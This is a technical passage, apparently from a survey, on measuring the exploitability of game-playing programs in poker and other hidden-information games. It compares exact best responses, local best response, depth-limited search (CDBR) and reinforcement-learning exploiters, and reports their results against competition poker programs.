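The software performs the tree walk in matrix form. For each sequence of a player's possible actions, it stores the product of the probabilities that the player's policy gives to those actions. If the vectors $x$ and $y$ hold these products for the two players, the first player's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ contains the payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the deals or dice rolls. When the target is the second player, $y$ is fixed, and $Ay$ gives the reach-weighted payoffs for all the exploiter's sequences at once. A single pass from the end of the game to the beginning then picks the best action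 in each of the exploiter's information states.

This representation is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree, and the program generates $A$ piece by piece instead of storing it. In tests on one machine, it computed best responses in 11 to 47 seconds. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for this research, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

Rudolph and colleagues used the software to compare three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), which adjust a policy's probabilities directly towards higher payoffs, with four specialised algorithms (NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD). Many researchers thought that ordinary reinforcement learning through self-play fails in games with hidden information, and designed special algorithms to replace it. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the generic methods would do at least as well if researchers tuned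 them properly.

For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, which makes 5,250 training runs. They then repeated the five best combinations with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs for a total of 7,000. The new seeds are important because the best of 50 combinations probably scored well partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic methods. NFSP and R-NaD came close to or matched them in some cases, PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The three generic methods performed about equally well, and did best when the entropy coefficient, which rewards a policy for randomising, was between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, which may be why PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons.

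The evidence is strong for these five games, but Rudolph and colleagues stress that they haven't proved the general claim. Four of the games are much alike. The team tested only one algorithm from each of three specialised families, one of which has dozens of variants, and they themselves tuned the algorithms they expected to lose. More training might also have changed the ranking, since preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps.

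They criticize the two measures that researchers had used instead. The first is exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, where an agent sees the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn nearly exact probabilities for them. A large game requires a different skill, playing well in situations the agent has never seen. The second is head-to-head play in large games, which may not produce a ranking and for which different papers use different opponents. In their own experiments, however, head-to-head results followed much the same pattern as exploitability. They still used approximate exploitability to check their version of MMD, by reproducing approximate figures from an earlier paper.

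### When to use the exact method

The exact method is feasible if the game is small enough and the target policy runs fast enough. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe Abrupt Dark Hex and the Liar's Dice game above as the largest sizes they could feasibly compute. In games of moderate size, their training method had at least 15% lower exact exploitability than well-tuned alternatives. They report match results instead for the card game Dou Dizhu and for no-limit hold'em. Limit hold'em is far larger than any of Rudolph and colleagues' games, but its public betting and easily ranked hands allow shortcuts that many games lack.

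Computing an exact best response requires the target's action probabilities in every information state, so the target's speed matters. A neural network can supply millions of these fairly quickly, but a program that searches before each move may not. At one second per search, a single processor would take 316 days to cover every information state in Abrupt Dark Hex once.

The results of a search can also vary from run to run, so *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* runs the search 20 times in each information state and averages the results into a table. It does this only for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a small version of Liar's Dice, and puts the practical limit at about 100,000 information states. The best response to such a table is exact, but it also exploits random variation in those 20 runs. The measured exploitability is therefore slightly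 too high on average, and is not a strict lower bound on the program's own exploitability.

Small games remain useful when an experiment needs many precise measurements. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* studies agents that change their policy as they learn about an opponent. It uses Leduc poker because the game is small enough to evaluate every reported policy over the full tree, without sampling noise. Lockhart and colleagues use exact best responses in training. At every iteration, they compute the exact best response to each player's current policy, then adjust that policy to do better against it.

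Researchers should generally use the exact method whenever they can tabulate the target's policy and have enough compute for one pass through the game. Current software can handle games of up to about 30 million information states, and larger ones with a structure like poker's. If the game is too large, researchers can still use a reduced version, with a smaller board or fewer cards, to test a training method or measure how much an approximate exploiter misses. They can't use it to measure the exploitability of a policy trained for the full game, because the policy trained on the reduced version is a different policy.

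When a game is too large for the exact method, researchers have to run an approximate exploiter in the game itself to estimate how exploitable a particular policy is. *NashPG* (2025) is a good example to follow. It reports exact exploitability for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. In larger games, it trains a PPO exploiter from scratch against each saved version of the tested policy and also reports head-to-head matches.

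## Local best response and deeper search in poker

No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact best response, so before 2016 researchers compared no-limit programs only by their match results. Lisý and Bowling then introduced local best response (LBR), an exploiter that looks just one action ahead. LBR plays many ordinary hands against the target and calculates what to do at each decision, rather than preparing a complete policy in advance. Its average winnings estimate a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

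### How LBR chooses an action

LBR tracks the target's range throughout the hand. At the start, it gives equal probability to each of the 1,225 two-card hands that don't contain either of LBR's own cards. Whenever the target acts, LBR uses Bayes' rule to update $r(h)$, the probability that the target holds hand $h$. This calculation uses no abstraction, so LBR distinguishes every hand either player could hold, even if the target's own policy treats some of them as identical. Lisý and Bowling consider this exact treatment of the cards to be LBR's main advantage.

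On its turn, LBR calculates $w$, its probability of winning at showdown, by averaging its chance of beating the target's range over every way of dealing the remaining public cards. It then values each candidate action by assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. The target may fold in reply to a bet, but if it stays in, both players check or call until the end.

Folding is worth zero, because the chips LBR has already put in the pot are gone whatever it does next. Let $P$ be the number of chips in the pot, including any bet the target has just made, and let $c$ be the number LBR must add to call. Calling wins the pot with probability $w$ and loses the call otherwise:

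$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1 - w)c.$$

If the target bets 10 chips into a pot of 10, then $P = 20$ and $c = 10$. Calling is worth $20w - 10(1 - w)$, which is positive if LBR wins more than a third of the time.

The value of a bet also depends on which hands the target would fold. LBR looks up the target's folding probability for every hand in the range and adds them up, weighted by $r(h)$, to get the total probability of a fold, $f$. It then removes the folded hands from the range, rescales what is left, and calculates a new showdown probability, $w'$, against the hands that stay in. For a bet or raise that adds $a$ chips beyond the call,

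$$U(a) = fP + (1 - f)\big[w'(P + a) - (1 - w')(c + a)\big].$$

The first term is the pot that LBR wins when the target folds. The bracketed term covers the case where the target calls, and LBR either wins the pot plus the target's extra $a$ chips or loses the chips it put in to call and raise. LBR takes the action with the highest value, and folds if no other action is worth more than zero.

For example, suppose all five public cards are on the table, the pot is 10, and LBR has no bet to call. The target's range is 40% weak hands, 40% medium hands and 20% strong hands, and LBR's hand beats only the weak ones. Checking wins the pot 40% of the time, so it is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$.

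LBR also considers a bet of 10. If the target would fold everything except its strong hands, LBR wins the pot 80% of the time and loses its bet the other 20%. The bet is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$, so LBR should bluff. If half of the target's medium hands would also call, the target folds only 60% of the time, and LBR loses its bet whenever the target calls. The bet is then worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, so LBR should check. Bluffing is better than checking only if fewer than a quarter of the medium hands would call.

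The size of the bet matters too. If the target would fold the same 80% of its range to a bet of 5, the bluff is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$. A sensible target would call a smaller bet more often, but a program that uses an abstraction may not, because it has to translate an unfamiliar bet into one of the few sizes in its abstraction and may treat 5 as 10. LBR can find this weakness only if a bet of 5 is on its list.

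LBR requires the target's action probabilities for every hand it could hold in the current public situation. Getting these is often practical even for programs that search during play, because the usual methods for solving the last part of a poker game solve it for all hands at once. Some programs translate bets at random, so a single query doesn't give their true probabilities. For these programs, Lisý and Bowling average several queries, then use a new, independent query to choose the target's actual move. Otherwise, LBR would have partial information about the outcome of the target's random choice and would no longer be a legal exploiter.

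### Results against competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested LBR on four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. All four play a solution to an abstraction that merges similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline. They expected it to be highly exploitable as well, since its developers had saved disk space through purification, which replaces random choices with the most likely action.

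The researchers varied which bets LBR could make. In the simplest setting, it could only fold or call. The next setting added a bet equal to the pot and an all-in bet, which commits the player's whole stack. For the Hyperborean programs, a third setting used the bet sizes in the program's own abstraction. The largest setting had 56 bets: the all-in bet and 55 bets sized relative to the pot. The smallest of these was 5% of the pot, and each was 15% larger than the one before, up to about 95 times the pot.

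They also varied when LBR could use these options. It either chose freely in all four betting rounds or only checked and called in the first two. Each result covers 50,000 deals, each played from both seats. The table gives LBR's winnings in mBB/h with 95% confidence intervals.

| LBR's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
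| Fold, call | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Target's own bet sizes | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 bets | All | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

All four programs were extremely exploitable. Even Act1, which lost the least, lost 3,302 ± 122 mBB/h in LBR's best setting. Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5% confidence that each program's exploitability is above 3,180 mBB/h, the bottom of that interval, which is more than four times what a program loses by folding every hand. The match results did not reveal this, since the margins between the top programs in 2016 were under a hundredth of what LBR won.

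Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the competition, but LBR's best result was 3,302 against Act1 and 4,020 against Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable program in their experiments. This is the most likely reading, but the figures don't prove it, because LBR gives only lower bounds on exploitability and may have come closer to a best response against Slumbot than against Act1. With all 56 bets available in every round, LBR won more from Act1 (2,429) than from Slumbot (763).

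The different settings also help to locate the weakness. When LBR could only call or fold, it won at least 400 mBB/h from every program. Most of its winnings came once it could also bet the pot or go all-in. Adding dozens of other bet sizes increased its winnings by about 1,000 mBB/h against Hyperborean 2013, 800 against Hyperborean 2014 and 700 against Act1, but slightly reduced them against Slumbot.

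Two possible causes are that the programs merge hands that are not really the same and that they translate bets that are not in their abstraction. Hyperborean never has to translate a bet when LBR uses only the bet sizes in its abstraction, yet LBR still won 4,789 mBB/h from the 2014 version, about as much as with all 56 bets. Against the 2013 version, LBR won more than 4,700 with the sizes in the abstraction, and unfamiliar sizes added roughly 300. Since programs like these are generally close to an equilibrium within their own abstraction, Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the loss to the merging of hands.

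LBR did worse against other programs. When limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, it lost to a program that doesn't merge hands at all and, as Schmid reports, to DeepStack, which searches during play.

### Why more options can make LBR win less

LBR won 763 mBB/h from Slumbot when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in all four rounds. When it had to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 3,763 mBB/h, nearly five times as much. Against Hyperborean 2013, the same restriction increased its winnings eightfold.

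A true best response could never gain from a restriction like this. The unrestricted exploiter can also check and call, so it could always copy the restricted one and win just as much. LBR does worse with more freedom because it compares betting now with never betting again, and leaves out the option of betting later.

The effect is easiest to see against a target that always calls. The best response waits until all the public cards are out, then goes all-in whenever it has more than a 50% chance of winning. It would go all-in on half of the hands, win three quarters of these and lose the rest. With stacks of 200 big blinds, its expected winnings are about $\tfrac12 \times (\tfrac34 - \tfrac14) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds per hand.

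Suppose LBR has a 55% chance of winning before any public cards appear. If it goes all-in at that point, the target calls, and LBR earns $(0.55 - 0.45) \times 200 = 20$ big blinds on average. Checking to the end for a small pot would earn much less, so LBR goes all-in immediately.

But suppose that once the public cards are out, its chance of winning will be either 90% or 20%, with equal probability. By waiting, it could go all-in only in the good case, where it would earn $(0.9 - 0.1) \times 200 = 160$ big blinds. In the bad case it could check and lose no more than its blind. Waiting is therefore worth about 80 big blinds, four times as much as betting straight away.

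In Lisý and Bowling's test, LBR won 34 big blinds per hand from the always-call policy when it could bet in every round, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two. If it can bet only in the last round, it wins the full 50 in expectation.

Real programs don't always call, which gives LBR a further reason to wait. A large early bet may make the target fold while the pot is small, even though it would have put in much more money later. The fold also ends the hand before the target's later actions reveal more about its cards. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, LBR is probably more likely to find one that looks slightly better than checking, and so to end the hand too soon.

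Waiting helps only because it stops LBR from betting too early. When LBR could only fold or call, waiting slightly reduced its winnings against the three programs Lisý and Bowling tested this way. Against a target that picks legal actions at random, waiting cut LBR's winnings from 15.7 big blinds per hand to 2.2.

LBR's winnings don't depend only on how many rounds it bets in. Schmid reports a version that could use all 56 bets in the second round but only check, call or fold in the others. It won 1,227 ± 79 mBB/h from Slumbot and 847 ± 78 from Act1, much less than LBR won when it used the same bets in the last two rounds. The Slumbot result is still higher than the 763 LBR won with 56 bets in every round.

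Each of these figures is a valid lower bound, so the highest one is the most informative. A researcher who tested Slumbot only with the largest set of options would have reported 763 and concluded that it was about as exploitable as a program that always folds. The better settings show that Slumbot is at least five times as exploitable as that program.

Researchers still use the delayed version. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) evaluates its no-limit hold'em policies with an LBR that always checks or calls in the first two rounds, then chooses among folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. The paper's stated reason is that LBR is more effective when the target has more opportunities to make mistakes. The 2016 results make the delay a sensible default, but it doesn't work against every target.

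### A policy that beat the recommended settings

Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, found almost the opposite pattern. They used ARMAC, a reinforcement-learning method modelled on CFR, to train a neural network to play a version of no-limit hold'em that allowed only folding, calling, betting the pot or going all-in. They tested the network against three versions of LBR. The figures below are LBR's winnings in chips per hand, not mBB/h, with 95% confidence intervals.

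| LBR's options | Untrained network | After one hour of training | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call, pot, all-in in every round | 704 ± 191 | −561 ± 163 | −519 ± 81 |
| Fold or call in the first two rounds, all four actions afterwards | 230 ± 222 | −427 ± 140 | −867 ± 87 |
| Fold, call in every round | – | – | 46 ± 26 |

The version closest to Lisý and Bowling's recommended setting did worst, losing 867 chips per hand to the trained policy. Only the version that never bets won anything. Its win rate of 46 chips per hand, measured after 18 days of training, is the only informative lower bound in the last column.

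This order is again impossible for true best responses. The fold-and-call version has fewer options than the other two, so a best response with all four actions would win at least as much. Gruslys and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive. They had tested their LBR implementations against a random player and matched Lisý and Bowling's figures, which makes a programming error less likely.

A plausible explanation is that LBR overestimates the value of betting. It assumes that a target that doesn't fold will call and then check to the end, but a reasonably good player may raise, or bet in a later round. LBR then has to fold and lose its bet, or put in more money to continue, and its calculation doesn't include either possibility. The fold-and-call version avoids this mistake because it never bets.

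The column for one hour of training shows that the network was already beating both versions of LBR that can bet. A researcher who used only those two would have had no evidence of remaining weakness and no way to measure whether further training was helping. Gruslys and colleagues instead used the fold-and-call version to track the policy's progress over the 18 days.

It is therefore worth running LBR with several sets of options, including very limited ones, before comparing policies by the results. A policy that loses less to one version of LBR may be closer to optimal, as Lisý and Bowling suggest is likely when the difference is large, or it may just be better at exploiting that version's mistakes.

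### Replacing the crude assumption

Lisý and Bowling point out that LBR could look further ahead or use a better estimate of how the hand will continue, but this would take more computation. LBR currently assumes that both players will check or call to the end of the hand. That assumption makes sense only in poker, so in other games researchers need another way to value the position after the exploiter's move.

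*PokaiTrainer* (2026), a study of programs for competitive Pokémon battles, uses a fixed evaluation of the resulting position instead. At every decision, the exploiter receives the agent's action probabilities and chooses the reply that scores best against them. Its win rate over 256 games gives the lower bound. A rate of 50% means the exploiter has found no weakness.

One version of the agent chose its moves with decoupled UCT, a tree search that treats the two players' simultaneous choices separately. This version was competitive against fixed opponents, but the exploiter found weaknesses in it under every method tested for turning search results into moves. However, the test can't rule out small weaknesses, because with 256 games a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

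*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) replaces both parts of LBR's shortcut. Its method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), searches several actions ahead and uses a general value function to estimate what happens after that. CDBR can be used in any game for which researchers can build such a value function.

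A value function in a game like poker takes the public situation and both players' ranges as input. It returns the expected payoff for every private hand if both players play optimally from then on. Researchers usually train a neural network to approximate it. DeepStack and similar programs use such value functions to search for near-optimal play, so a suitable one may already exist.

CDBR first builds the part of the game tree that covers the next few actions. The target follows its actual policy within this part, and the value function supplies the payoffs at the edge. CDBR then looks for the exploiter's policy that earns the most under these conditions, and plays it. When the hand moves beyond the solved part, CDBR updates both ranges and builds the next part, without revising its earlier decisions. Near the end of the hand, the search reaches the final payoffs and no longer needs the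 value function.

CDBR has to choose actions for all its hands together, whereas an exact best response can choose the best action for each hand separately. This is because CDBR's value function treats the target as an optimal player from the edge of the search onward, and an optimal player would draw conclusions from how the exploiter had played. If the exploiter bet only with strong hands, for example, the values would be those for a target that folds to the exploiter from then on. The payoffs at the edge therefore depend on the exploiter's whole policy, so CDBR runs CFR+ on each part of the tree, adjusting the policy repeatedly until it settles.

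This assumption is often wrong, since the real target will keep making mistakes. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) explain in the short conference version of the paper that an accurate prediction would require a separate value function for each target. Training one takes a lot of computation, whereas the general value function lets CDBR respond immediately to a new target.

### What CDBR guarantees

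With a perfect value function and enough computing time on each part of the tree, CDBR wins at least the game value against any target, so it can't lose on average over both seats. LBR has no such guarantee, as its losses to the ARMAC policy show.

CDBR's expected payoff is at least the game value, which can be shown by going through the hand one search at a time. In the first search, CDBR's options include its part of an equilibrium, which would earn at least the game value whatever the target did. CDBR picks the policy with the highest estimated payoff, so that estimate is at least the game value. Each later search replaces an assumption of optimal play with the target's actual moves. Optimal play was the worst case for the exploiter, so the estimate can't fall. By the end of the hand, it equals the real expected payoff.

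In practice, each search stops slightly short of the optimum and the value function is only approximate. For an exploiter in the first seat, the theorem in Milec and colleagues' paper gives

$$u_1(\text{CDBR}, \pi_2) \ge v_1 - K\varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_V \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} n_k,$$

where $\pi_2$ is the target's policy and $K$ is the number of parts into which CDBR divides the game. The errors of each search and of the value function are at most $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_V$, and $n_k$ is the number of information states at the edge of part $k$. The last part has no value-function error because it runs to the end of the game. In hold'em, a single public situation at the edge can contain more than a thousand possible hands for each player, so even a small error could make the formal guarantee very weak.

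The guarantee only rules out negative results. A result of zero would still give no new information, and the guarantee doesn't establish how close CDBR comes to the best response.

Searching further ahead can make CDBR do worse. Milec and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The exploiter secretly chooses heads or tails, and then the target does the same. If the choices differ, the exploiter gets nothing. If both are heads, the exploiter gets 1 point. If both are tails, the target decides whether to give the exploiter 1 point or 10. An optimal target would always give 1, so the game value is 0.5. The actual target chooses heads two thirds of the time and always gives 10.

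| What the search covers | Exploiter's choice | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exploiter's own choice | Heads and tails half the time each | 2 |
| The target's choice of heads or tails as well | Always heads | 0.67 |
| The whole game | Always tails | 3.33 |

The shortest search assumes that the target plays optimally, so the exploiter randomises and wins some of the 10-point payoffs by chance. A search that goes one step further finds that the target chooses heads too often, but still assumes that the target would lose only 1 point for tails. The exploiter therefore always chooses heads and never gets the larger payoff. Only the full search finds the larger mistake. All three results are above the game value, as the guarantee requires, but the deepest search may not give the tightest bound, so researchers should try several depths, just as they should with sets of options for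 LBR.

### Results in small games

Milec and colleagues tested CDBR in Leduc poker and in Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prizes with numbered cards. They compared its gain, meaning its winnings above the game value, with that of an exact best response.

Against a random target in Leduc, CDBR achieved 74.4% of the possible gain when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three actions and 97.1% with five. In three sizes of Goofspiel, it achieved between 90.7% and 98.5% with one action and 100% with three. Looking three turns ahead covers less than a third of the largest version, so CDBR could exploit the target fully without searching most of the game.

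Against a random policy, the trained exploiter from *Approximate Exploitability* achieved 98% of the possible gain in Leduc and between 95% and 97% in Goofspiel. It did slightly better than CDBR in Leduc and slightly worse in Goofspiel once CDBR looked at least three actions ahead. Even the equilibrium policy that earns the most against this target achieved only 32.6% in Leduc. A random policy constantly makes obvious mistakes, so these percentages probably overstate how well either exploiter would do against a stronger target.

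Milec and colleagues also used policies from the early stages of CFR as targets, and these become harder to exploit with each iteration. In Leduc, CDBR did about as well as LBR with a short search and better with deeper ones. LBR could no longer win anything from the policy CFR produced after 34 iterations, and it did worse against later ones. CDBR never fell below the game value. As the heads-or-tails game suggests, deeper searches did not always win more than shallower ones.

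Most of these small-game experiments used an exact value function, computed by solving the game. Milec and colleagues also tested a version with a neural network, but only with a search one action deep. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the method works in principle than that it can tolerate the errors of a learned value function.

### Results against a newer Slumbot

No-limit hold'em is the more demanding test because nobody can calculate the value function exactly. Milec and colleagues ran CDBR and LBR against Slumbot, allowing each to fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mBB/h, and LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mBB/h. The difference of 386 is too large to attribute to chance, so the deeper search gave a clearly tighter bound. However, both exploiters used only two bet sizes and might have missed weaknesses that other sizes would expose.

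The trained exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability* had won 1,259 from this Slumbot with the same four actions, but that figure has no confidence interval. Milec and colleagues argue that CDBR's advantage over the trained exploiter would be statistically significant if the original test had covered more than 50,000 hands, which they assume but could not confirm.

None of these results can be compared with the 2016 figures, because the Slumbot policies were different. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, confirmed that he gave Milec and colleagues the same policy used in *Approximate Exploitability*, not the one Lisý and Bowling had tested. The published figures of 4,020 mBB/h for LBR and 1,774 for CDBR therefore don't show that LBR, the simpler method, is better. CDBR won more in the only comparison against the same target.

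The rerun also shows that LBR settings that work well against one version of a program may not suit the next. Making LBR check or call in the first two rounds had greatly increased its winnings against the 2016 Slumbot, but Milec and colleagues found that this didn't help against the newer version. They therefore reported the result without that restriction.

The newer Slumbot may well be less exploitable, since LBR won only about a third as much from it as from the 2016 version. But LBR may also be less suited to exploiting the new policy, and it missed at least part of the weakness, because CDBR won more. Even so, a loss of 1,774 mBB/h is more than twice what Slumbot would lose by folding every hand.

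## Training an exploiter with reinforcement learning

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, and CDBR assumes that the target will play optimally beyond the edge of the search. Both assumptions are usually wrong. An exploiter trained with reinforcement learning needs neither, because it plays many games against the target and learns from the results what each action is worth. It can also be used in games that lack a good rule of thumb or value function. But every target needs its own training run, and when the exploiter wins little, it can be hard to tell whether the training failed or the target is strong.

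### Setting up the training

Researchers first freeze the target, so its moves become part of the exploiter's environment. The exploiter should observe its whole information state, including the history of play. A network that sees only the current position is still a legal exploiter, but in a game like poker it can't use the target's earlier actions as evidence about the target's hand. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the input matters for a no-limit hold'em program that learned by self-play. The program's network receives the cards as six grids, each with one square per card in the deck, and the betting as 24 grids, one for each of up to six actions in each round. Removing the betting history lowered the program's Elo rating, a score based on match results, from 1,597 to 896. Replacing the grids with plain lists of numbers lowered it to 78.

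The reward should be the game's payoff, including losses. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the reward for bargaining agents did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal that was worse than no deal, and the agents learned through reinforcement learning to close deals. An exploiter trained with the same reward could learn to accept losing trades. Researchers can add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but the final measurement has to use the true payoffs.

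An exploiter that starts from random weights has to learn both the game and the target's weaknesses. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* suggests first training the network to predict what happens when the target plays itself. An exploiter that copied the target would break even on average over both seats, but it would win some games and could learn from them.

Training can begin against an easier version of the target, such as one that searches less, but it should end against the version being evaluated.

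### Learners that only play

A model-free learner needs only the target's actual moves, because it doesn't plan ahead or simulate the target. It therefore works even if the target's move probabilities are hidden.

One common choice is a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected payoff of taking action $a$ in information state $s$ and playing well afterwards. After each move, training pushes this estimate towards

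$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward the exploiter just received and $s'$ is the next information state in which it acts. (After the last move, only $r$ remains.) The exploiter usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

Dewey and colleagues trained DQN exploiters against their Liar's Poker program, Solly. Each exploiter had three hidden layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps, learning from random batches of 32 moves drawn from the latest 100,000. It made random moves throughout training, eventually 10% of the time, but none during tests, because they would have loosened the lower bound on Solly's exploitability. Dewey and colleagues measured its winnings over 1,000 rounds after every 5,000 steps and averaged the last ten tests.

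In the three-player game, the early version of Solly, trained for only 10,000 steps, lost about 1 unit per round, half the maximum. The later versions lost about 0.25 units per round and were about equally hard to exploit from all three seats.

These networks are small, but Dewey and colleagues argue that learning to beat a fixed target is much simpler than the self-play that produced Solly. They also tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large and batches of 128, and it did not win more. Network size is therefore probably not the bottleneck, although a longer run or a different algorithm might still have won more.

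In the two-player game, a trained exploiter found a clear weakness in Solly, winning 12 units per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players had won 4 units per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands, so the standard error was 10 and the result was too uncertain to tell whether Solly had a weakness.

PPO, the other common choice, adjusts the exploiter's action probabilities directly. It limits each update, typically by ignoring any increase in a good action's probability beyond 20%. But it sets no limit when an action turned out badly and the new policy has already made it much more likely, so a single example can dominate the update. Li and colleagues found that this, together with the huge swings in winnings from hand to hand that poker exploiters also face, made PPO hard to train in no-limit hold'em. Adding a limit for that case raised their program's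 Elo rating from 1,257 to 1,308. Also capping the wins and losses the network learns from at the chips each player has put in the pot raised it to 1,597.

Li and colleagues also propose a trained exploiter as one of their standard tests for no-limit programs. A DQN or PPO learner trains against the target, then plays long matches against it to measure the exploiter's winnings. But their exploitability result for their own program comes from LBR, which lost more than 335 mBB/h to the program over 40,000 hands. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the program is flawless, but still describe its exploitability as low.

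That conclusion is too strong. LBR also lost heavily to the ARMAC policy, yet a version of LBR that never bet still beat it. A trained exploiter, which Li and colleagues themselves recommend, would have been a more informative test here.

### How ISMCTS-BR chooses a move

If the target's action probabilities are available, the exploiter can use them to plan. *Approximate Exploitability* introduces ISMCTS-BR, which combines this kind of planning with a neural network in much the same way as AlphaZero. The name stands for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response". The algorithm chooses each move by running many simulations, 800 in the preprint's hidden-information games. Each simulation has four steps:

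1. The algorithm samples a complete state of the game, including the target's hidden cards, that fits everything the exploiter has observed.
2. It plays forward from that state. At the target's turns it draws an action from the target's policy, and at its own turns it picks an action by the rule below.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, it adds the situation to the tree and asks the network for its value. If the game ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
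4. It adds the result to the running averages for the actions that led there.

At its own turns, the search picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives it, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the situation and tried the action, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours actions with high $P(s,a)$ that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries an action more often, so the choice gradually comes to depend mostly on $Q(s,a)$.

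The search stores these averages by information state, so simulations that the exploiter can't tell apart share the same averages even when the target holds different cards. This prevents the exploiter from basing its actions on cards it can't see.

After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. These frequencies also become training data. The network learns to predict them, along with the final result of the game, by minimising

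$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $v$ the predicted one, $\pi(a)$ is the share of simulations that tried action $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's probability for it. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next searches more accurate, and those searches provide better training data.

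The search appears to account for much of the method's strength. When Timbers and colleagues varied the settings in hidden-information games, the number of search simulations had a very large effect, and the only other settings that mattered controlled how the simulations ran in parallel. The type of network, the learning rule and the amount of exploration made little difference.

### Why the hidden state must come from the right distribution

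The samples in the first step must reflect how the target has played, so ISMCTS-BR draws hidden states from their exact distribution given the target's actions so far. In poker, this distribution is the target's range.

An earlier algorithm, IS-MCTS, doesn't sample from this distribution, so although it can exploit simple programs, it doesn't converge to a best response however long it runs. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the target bets only with the king, and it has just bet while the exploiter holds the queen. A search that deals the target's card at random gives it the king or the jack with equal probability. Calling then appears to win two chips as often as it loses two, for an average of 0, while folding loses one chip. The exploiter therefore calls and loses two chips every time, because the target always has the king.

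More simulations only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value of 0. With the correct probabilities, the target always has the king, calling is worth −2, and the exploiter folds. Training the network doesn't fix this either, because it learns its move probabilities from the faulty search.

To use the correct distribution, the exploiter has to list every hidden state the target could be in and calculate its probability. This is practical in hold'em, where the target has at most 1,326 possible hands, but infeasible in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. Timbers and colleagues suggest using a learned model to supply plausible target actions, or replacing the search with a different planning algorithm. A model-free learner avoids the problem because it learns from the hidden states that come up in play, without calculating their probabilities.

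### Planning against a stand-in

The search uses the target's policy in every simulation, which takes a lot of computation if the target is itself a search program. Suppose both players use 800 simulations per move. In about half of the 800 situations that the exploiter adds to its tree, it will be the target's turn, and each of these would need a separate 800-simulation search. A single exploiter move could then require several hundred thousand network evaluations.

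The usual solution is to plan against a faster stand-in for the target but still play against the target itself, which keeps the bound valid. If the target combines a network with search, the network's move probabilities are an obvious stand-in. Otherwise, researchers can train a new network to imitate the target.

A poor stand-in can make the bound looser in two ways. It may predict the wrong replies, so the exploiter plans for mistakes that the real target doesn't make. In a game with hidden information, it also distorts the exploiter's estimate of the target's range, the probabilities of the hands the target might hold. If the real target bluffs and the stand-in never does, the exploiter will treat every bet as a strong hand and fold too often. In the worst case, the stand-in gives zero probability to an action the target has just taken, so Bayes' rule rules out every hand. Giving each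 action a small minimum probability avoids this.

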